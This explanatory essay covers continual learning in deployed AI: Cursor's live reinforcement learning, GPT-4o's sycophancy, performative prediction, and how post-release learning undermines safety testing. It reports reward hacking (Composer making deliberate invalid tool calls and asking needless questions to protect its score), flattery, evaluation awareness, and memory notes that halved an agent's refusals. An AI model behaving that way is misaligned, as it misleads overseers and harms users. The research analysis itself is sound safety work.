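OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It did not list removing users' ratings from the reward among these changes. According to The Decoder, the version restored by the rollback also had trouble with sycophancy.

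### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor updates its models from users' reactions far more often. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

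$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the ones that disappeared were ones they would have rejected.

Frequent releases are part of the method. Tab's training estimates the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ from

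$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The formula is exact only if the suggestions came from the current model. Once the weights change, the old reactions are out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

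Composer is a larger model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main phases of training, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer, so it also trains Composer on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe the cycle:

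1. Cursor releases the current version and records how users respond, collecting billions of tokens.
2. Its software turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark of software engineering tasks, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

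A cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up, and responses took 10.3% less time. The post gives no starting rates or margins of error. If 10% of users had sent dissatisfied follow-ups before and the change is relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%, a modest improvement that might still matter a lot across so many users.

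Live training can refine a good model but can't easily create one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, adds that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a user provides only one attempt. A failed attempt in live use also affects a customer, while one in a simulation wastes some computing time.

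### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, which are the model's requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

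In the second case, Composer learned to put off difficult or risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

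Suppose a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one −1. An edit with probability $p$ of success then earns $2p-1$ on average. If a broken call or a question effectively earns 0, either is better than attempting the edit whenever $p$ is below 50%. Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0, but Cursor wants Tab to hold back when a suggestion is too likely to be rejected, and the programmer can just keep typing. When Composer avoids an edit, the programmer still has the bug they asked it to fix.

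Composer's questions also complicate Plaut's proposal that agents should ask for help. Plaut's coffee robot should ask because the answer could change what it does, but Composer learned to ask because asking protected its score. A developer who saw only that an agent was asking more questions could mistake score protection for caution.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want working code and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

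The argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. Both hacks happened because the reward failed to do this. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues don't attribute the discovery of either hack to users' complaints.

GPT-4o is a stronger counterexample because the thumbs data accurately recorded what users liked at the time, and nobody had to exploit a gap in the software. People in the trial preferred a model that flattered them, so flattery registered as an improvement in the ratings, even though it wasn't good for them.

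In Cursor's favour, users did eventually expose the flattery. The Decoder describes a massive backlash, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But users complained publicly, outside the reward system, and a company that only counts clicks can miss such complaints. Replaying past conversations before release would reveal the flattery only if the graders were looking for it. About four days passed between the start of the GPT-4o release and the start of the rollback. A five-hour update cycle could produce 19 versions in that time, each trained on reactions to a fault that nobody had yet identified.

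Programming provides better feedback than conversation, because code often visibly works or fails. Live use also removes one opportunity to cheat. Cassano says models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks that earn more reward there. Even so, users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit, so an edit that fixes a bug but creates a security hole nobody finds for six months counts as a success. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that users notice quickly and dislike.

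### Other products trained this way

Cursor's two products still seem to be the clearest public examples of training on live use every few hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain noted in their description of Tab that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Dzhulgakov thinks that other companies with their own applications should also train models on how people use those applications.

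Cursor's methods may spread through its new owner. SpaceX has bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In July, Moon (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI unit had launched Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (*SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By the end of November, the Cursor product had become Grok Build, but it kept the software that runs its agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The joint training does not establish that Grok itself learns from live use.

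### When repeated retraining settles

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has published measurements of how much its model changes the data for later updates. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such effects. The paper defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

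Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that arise when a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then chooses the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

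$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the weights change. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their best setting. $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change when the weights or the data change. Roughly, changing the weights must shift the data only weakly compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

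In the simplest example, the model has one weight, $\theta$, which is also its prediction. The outcome is always $1+\varepsilon\theta$, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1+\varepsilon\theta$. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$.

| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ if $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
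| $\theta$ if $\varepsilon=1.2$ | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | Grows without limit |

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the model settles at 2, where its prediction is correct, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, a stable value exists at −5, but retraining from anywhere else moves the model further away. Each new version fits the previous data perfectly, but its error on the data it then produces is 20% larger than the last version's. After ten retrainings $\theta$ is about 26, and a company that retrains every five hours would reach that value in about two days.

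For a chatbot, $\theta$ might stand for how agreeable it is, and the outcome for how much agreement its users reward. The feedback would be strong if users quickly got used to agreement and came to expect more, or if those who disliked it left. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-4o, and it isn't needed to explain the update, because people preferred the flattering version as soon as they tried it.

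Developers may be able to control strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. In the example above, this changes the update to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1+\varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}$$

which settles whenever the size of $\varepsilon$ is less than $1+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the model converges to 3.33 instead of running away. Its prediction is then permanently too low, because the outcome at that point is 5. But if a model scores many items and the feedback is equally strong for all of them, its scores end up proportional to the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. A video site that predicts viewing time could thus still rank its videos by quality. If the feedback differs between videos, the ranking can be wrong.

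Hardt also shows how to use three successive versions to measure the feedback. In the runaway example, $\theta$ rises by 1.2 and then by 1.44, so $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of these changes, 1.2. A company that retrains several times a day could in principle detect a dangerous loop within hours. The calculation fails if users' needs are also changing for other reasons, as they usually are.

The main limitation for safety is that a stable result can be bad. Hardt assumes that part of people's reaction does not depend on the model, and proves that retraining finds that part. If it includes a liking for flattery, retraining will settle on a model that flatters.

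### Incentives to change the users

A stable model is not necessarily the one with the lowest loss either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two types of people, in which predicting an outcome makes it more likely. People of the first type do something with probability $0.7+0.2\theta$, and the model predicts $0.5+\theta$. For the second type, the probability is $0.3-0.2\theta$ and the model predicts $0.5-\theta$.

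| | Stable model | Model with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted probability for the first type | 75% | 83% |
| Actual probability | 75% | 77% |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The other model is overconfident but has a lower loss, because its stronger predictions have made people more predictable. Ordinary retraining does not lead to the overconfident model, because each round treats the existing data as fixed. A developer might find it by trying several models on users and keeping the one with the best results.

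Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a system meant to predict people better may change them instead, because that also improves its score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system does not act on it.

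Two small tests were designed to find out when hidden incentives start to affect behaviour. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. By doing this, the model accepts a larger error now to make its next task easier. In the other test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point next time. The designers want it to consider only the immediate reward, so it should never cooperate.

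With ordinary training, the models almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but the models now often changed their future data. Models that happened to do this had better scores when they were compared, so more copies of them survived. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also went wrong in three of five runs without this kind of selection, so selection is not the only cause.

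A simulated news service gave similar results. In the simulation, showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra shift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so tests of weaker ones would not have revealed the problem. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of shift into the simulation, so the results don't indicate how large the effect would be in a real product.

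One defence, called context swapping, keeps moving each model to a different environment so that it can't benefit from changes it made earlier. A company could do something similar by reassigning users between versions of its model. Context swapping worked well in the two small tests but not in the news service.

Tab's training formula is like the ordinary training in these experiments because it scores a suggestion only by the user's immediate reaction. Choosing between finished versions by how users behave later is more like population-based training. If OpenAI chose HH because people came back more often, it selected a model partly for its effect on their later behaviour. But choosing once among a few versions is much weaker selection than the experiments used. People may also return to a model because it is useful.

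The incentive could become stronger as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's users to check in every few hours or less often, and to judge finished work instead of single edits. With slower feedback, users should catch more of the faults they miss in the first hour. But they also have more time to change in ways that training rewards. For example, programmers who have stopped checking Composer's work will leave more of its edits in their code.

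## Testing a model that keeps changing after release

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before programmers receive it. Most companies update their models far less often, but they also train, freeze and test a model before releasing it. A model that learned while people were using it would keep changing, with no pause for testing. By June, its developers might know very little about the version people were using, even if they knew a great deal about the one they released in January.

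### Test results that go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez, illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The testers' report could then become wrong in several ways, even if nobody attacks the system:

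- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Users push back when it refuses a request. Most of them are harmless, so it learns to give way.
- It learns to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behaves more carefully there than elsewhere, which is a form of evaluation awareness.

A malicious user, like any other user, is satisfied when they get what they want, so a model that learns from users' satisfaction gets no signal in favour of refusing anyone.

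Chan makes a similar argument about model cards, the documents in which companies report a new model's test results. Like nutrition labels, they are useful only if the product stays the same. Safety training also assumes a fixed model, because it is too large and expensive a part of development to repeat after every update. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that learns about the business every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

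A model that learns after release mixes training and testing by design. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that machine learning students are taught to regard such mixing as "almost a sin".

### How an agent's goals might change

A changing model might lose skills or stop refusing requests it used to refuse, and its goals might also change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways a model's goals could change.

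One way a model can become misaligned after release is by training on work that nobody has vetted. Before release, developers choose what a model trains on, so they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job provides, which is in effect a new phase of training to do that job well. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales. The evidence for this route is fairly strong, since fine-tuning on narrow or harmless data has already weakened refusals and caused emergent misalignment. The post suggests regular character training, which teaches a model the values and personality its developers want, perhaps daily before each update goes live.

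Another route is reflection. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A person with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian, for example, and care mainly about maximising welfare. This could lead someone to take animals' suffering more seriously, or, in an extreme version, to favour killing everyone in order to end suffering. The post expects several things to prompt such reflection in an agent:

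- Its goals conflict, as when being helpful would mean being harmful.
- Its developers ask it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought.
- It meets a situation in which people's preferences are unclear.
- It changes its mind about what exists. An agent that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness is an illusion, and then have to decide what to value instead.

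Until recently, any conclusion a model reached in a conversation disappeared when the conversation ended. An agent with lasting memory can keep that conclusion and build on it. The post acknowledges that several other researchers doubt agents will question their main goals at all. An agent can assess whether a step in its plan is worthwhile without questioning whether it should follow instructions. The post's argument rests mostly on analogies with human philosophers, so it is much more speculative than the one about unvetted work.

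Goals might also spread between copies of a model through shared memory. Copies of Claude Code working on one task can already share a file of instructions. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, thinks some values would spread more easily than others. Unlike a copy that prefers short variable names, a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that give future copies the same aim. If one of 1,000 copies acquired such an aim, and each affected copy's notes converted two others every week, 729 copies would share it after six weeks.

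Something like this has happened indirectly, through users. Adele Lopez documented chatbot personas that persuaded users to start the same persona in other chats and to post prompts online that would help others do the same. The routes could also combine if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, turned it into a general goal through reflection, and passed it on.

### When safety training no longer comes last

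An advantage of doing safety work on a frozen model is that nothing changes the model afterwards. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* had already warned that alignment research assumes frozen weights, and the series works out some of the consequences.

An agent that accumulates memories is harder to test, even if its weights stay fixed. Automated tools can put a new model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent with months of memories may behave differently from one with none. Testers could invent a memory of the right length, but it would be much harder to make each entry follow from the agent's earlier actions, as it would in real use.

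Data filtering also becomes less useful. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as information about biological weapons, from a model's original training data. An agent that learns in use could acquire it later. Companies that offer fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset at once, but an attacker could feed a learning agent harmful data in small pieces that each look innocent.

According to the series, the severity of all these problems will probably depend on two properties of the updates. *Bounded* updates can change the agent only a limited amount from the version that developers tested, while *unbounded* ones can change it by any amount. People can read *legible* updates but not *opaque* ones. Both properties are matters of degree. An agent that keeps a page of notes has bounded, legible updates. If it trains a small, capped set of added weights, its updates are bounded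 but opaque. If it can go on changing all its weights indefinitely, they are unbounded and opaque.

According to the series, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates unless open-weight competitors do so first and gain a large advantage. Companies might still use them internally. But limiting how much an agent can store does not limit how much its behaviour can change, and experiments with text memory have produced large changes.

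### Notes that weakened refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They used the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent running on a 480-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder worked through three rounds of real software bugs and wrote down strategies that had helped. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

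The researchers then asked the agent for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory, but only 54.4% with its strategies in the prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter now led to neither a refusal nor working harmful code. Some of the drop in refusals may come simply from having a longer prompt about coding. Even so, readable notes about fixing bugs reduced refusals as much as many of the fine-tuning runs on harmless data did.

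A second experiment tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good ratings. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, the record led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassure a user who had been shot and suggest deep breathing. The seven models tested did nothing unsafe without the records, but when given them, they acted against the interests of users or the business in most cases. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the results show how easily a memory can mislead an agent but don't measure how often this would happen in real use.

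In another test, an agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds of customer service. Its safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded from this that refunds please customers. In contrast, when models retrained their own weights on tasks they generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The customer-service test used only ten questions at each check, so the exact timing of the collapse is uncertain.

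Agents can also change by writing tools and saving them for later use. One test of this used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, for example, an agent writes a program to unpack archives, then uses it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures came from flaws in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. Much of this is ordinary insecure programming, but a mistake in a saved tool can recur each time the agent reuses it.

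Finally, the researchers let software search for the best way to organise a model's work on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the search had arrived at the seemingly harmless method of producing three answers and combining them. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

The table shows the effect of adding a short warning to the prompt. For memory, the warning told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide for itself.

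| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Records of past ratings | Acted unsafely | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Organisation of the work | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The warnings helped, but none restored the original behaviour. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled by their own notes.

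### What readable memory makes possible

The main advantage of text memory is that people can delete it. In these experiments, the agents were safe, or much safer, with an empty memory, so deleting the notes should restore the earlier behaviour.

The series lists other benefits. A monitor can read what an agent has stored as well as what it is writing, so it can learn more about what the agent knows. Developers who notice a fault could correct it through the same quick learning process, without waiting for the next version. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. It is unclear, though, whether a method that teaches skills quickly will teach good behaviour equally well.

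A reviewer can read an agent's notes and still miss a dangerous one. "Customers who get refunds give high ratings" is probably true and looks harmless, but the danger comes from what the agent does with it. There may also be too much to read. If each agent writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day, 500 agents produce 5 million, so other models will have to do most of the checking.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) tries to automate part of this. It scores edits to an agent's skill files, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work, by whether they change a trait in the agent. The study tested only one trait, a tendency to seek data, on 63 public skills from a single repository. It warns that an attacker could use the same scores to design edits that escape detection. Scoring each edit separately could miss small changes that matter only in combination,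 and the study mostly leaves it to future work to combine them into a risk estimate for the whole agent.

### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

If text memory is safer, it matters how much an agent can learn with it. The blogger HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that text memory will be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its prompt and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the prompt can hold a million tokens, half of them reserved for the current task. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each has room for 50 days' worth. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them.

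This arrangement would let developers keep testing frozen models, since the weights would change only between releases. But a new model that passed its tests with an empty memory would be deployed with notes written by its predecessor, and nobody would have tested that combination.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain and AI safety, thinks notes cannot support the most ambitious kind of learning, which is inventing new fields and building further fields on them without outside help, as humanity has done over thousands of years. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all, but argues that if they can, their weights will have to change.

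In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on data with no trace of linear algebra, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Could it solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks? Byrnes predicts that it could not, for the following reason:

1. A language model processes its prompt in a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before.
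2. Linear algebra is a tower of concepts. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them.
3. If the concepts are not in the weights, the model has to work its way up the tower within those layers every time it produces a token.
4. Writing notes doesn't help, because the notes are just more text about concepts the model doesn't understand.

A human student would be in a different position, because weeks of study would change the student's brain. The textbook and their own notes would gradually start to make sense.

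One reply is that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. It can work something out in its last layers, write the result as text, and start from that text in its first layers when it produces the next token. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, it could perform up to 100,000 sequential steps. The model also keeps internal representations of the text it has processed, and these might work much like updated weights. Training could teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answers that such an explanation would only be a better textbook, and that no textbook could convey eigenvectors to a model in a single pass.

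The main question is how much understanding text can carry. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers that represent it inside the network. This is a severe limit, but people also pass on knowledge through words. Byrnes notes that nobody has run the experiment.

The reply also points out that automating AI research might not require anything as deep as reinventing linear algebra, because models already know the relevant fields from training. If so, agents with text memory could do most valuable work, and companies would have less reason to accept opaque updates. If Byrnes is right about weights, the pressure to use such updates will be greatest in open-ended research. According to the series, companies will probably keep these systems mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. Outsiders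 would then see the least of the versions that change fastest.

### Testing where a model might go

Chan suggests two existing methods that might still work on a changing model. One is to run classifiers on its inputs and outputs while people use it. Some of these classifiers read the model's internal activity, which takes far less compute than having a second language model check every reply. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks that the model's answer stays the same when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. That remains true after the laws change, so the test works even if nobody has updated the list of right answers.

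Both methods have gaps. A classifier that reads internal activity may become unreliable as updates change what that activity means. A car that broke the law both by day and at night would pass the metamorphic test. Chan says that nobody has yet applied either method to continual learning, and that they are probably not enough.

Barez proposes drift bounds, which would trigger a new test whenever a model moved too far from the tested version. What such a bound guarantees depends on how developers measure the distance. If the KL divergence between the two models' replies to harmful requests averages at most $K$, then

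$$\left|\,P_{\text{now}}(\text{complies})-P_{\text{tested}}(\text{complies})\,\right|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

With a divergence of $K=0.02$, a model that used to comply with 1% of harmful requests could now comply with up to 11%. Measuring the divergence on ordinary conversations would give a much weaker guarantee. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, a model could start complying with every such request while changing its behaviour in only 0.01% of conversations.

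Barez also hopes that researchers will learn to check directly whether the parts of a network that produce refusals have survived an update. This could be quicker than testing behaviour and might give earlier warning. However, those parts can change without making the model less safe. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the version of Mistral that complied with 1.0% of harmful requests had moved further from its original refusal direction than one that complied with 46.7%, so a limit on that distance would have flagged the safer model.

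The most developed proposal comes from Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They recommend testing the paths a system might take as well as its starting point:

1. Before release, run many copies through long series of interactions with simulated users, including attackers, and let each copy learn as it would in use.
2. At regular intervals, pause the learning and run ordinary tests of skill and safety.
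3. Use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system's behaviour will change, given its current state and what it is about to experience.
4. After release, use the monitor to warn developers before a system goes wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. First, small differences in experience might lead to large differences in behaviour, as small disturbances do in the weather. The refund that preceded the collapse in the customer-service experiment may be an example. Second, a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. If one history in 1,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, there is a 61% chance that it will appear in none of 500 simulated histories, yet about 1,000 of a million users would encounter it.

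They suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule $U$, under which two copies that have the same new experience $e$ become more alike:

$$\lVert U(z,e)-U(z',e)\rVert\le c\,\lVert z-z'\rVert,\qquad c<1$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the states of the two copies, including their weights and memories. If $c=0.9$, any difference between them shrinks to at most 0.5% of its original size after 50 updates. If differences instead grew by 10% per update, they would be 117 times as large after 50 updates. But a contractive system also loses the effects of its early experience at the same rate, so it would be predictable partly because it forgot what it had learned. Other options are to stop a system's learning at the point where predictions become unreliable, or to pause and reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer track it.

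### Rules for systems that keep learning

According to Barez, current regulation assumes a clear line between developing a system and using it. Continual learning blurs that line and makes it harder to tell which version caused an accident, or whether the fault lay in the original training or in what the system learned later. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) observes that regulating even static models has been hard. Some rules do address learning systems, mainly by having developers specify the permitted changes in advance.

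In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In its 2024 guidance for AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

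For example, the maker of a chest X-ray model could plan to retrain it whenever a hospital bought a new type of scanner. The plan would state what data to collect and how accurate the new version had to be before anyone used it. It would also need to define accuracy carefully, to avoid a problem like the one with the original Epic model's definition of sepsis.

Similarly, Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes at the first one. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a system that sends police patrols to an area may learn from the crimes those patrols record, which could lead it to send more patrols there.

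Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

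Specifying changes in advance suits a device with one job and a measurable error rate. A general-purpose agent might learn almost anything, and might learn different things for each user, so its developer could not list or test all the changes. It is also unclear how these rules would apply to an agent whose weights stay fixed while its notes change. The question matters because notes alone cut one agent's refusals almost in half.
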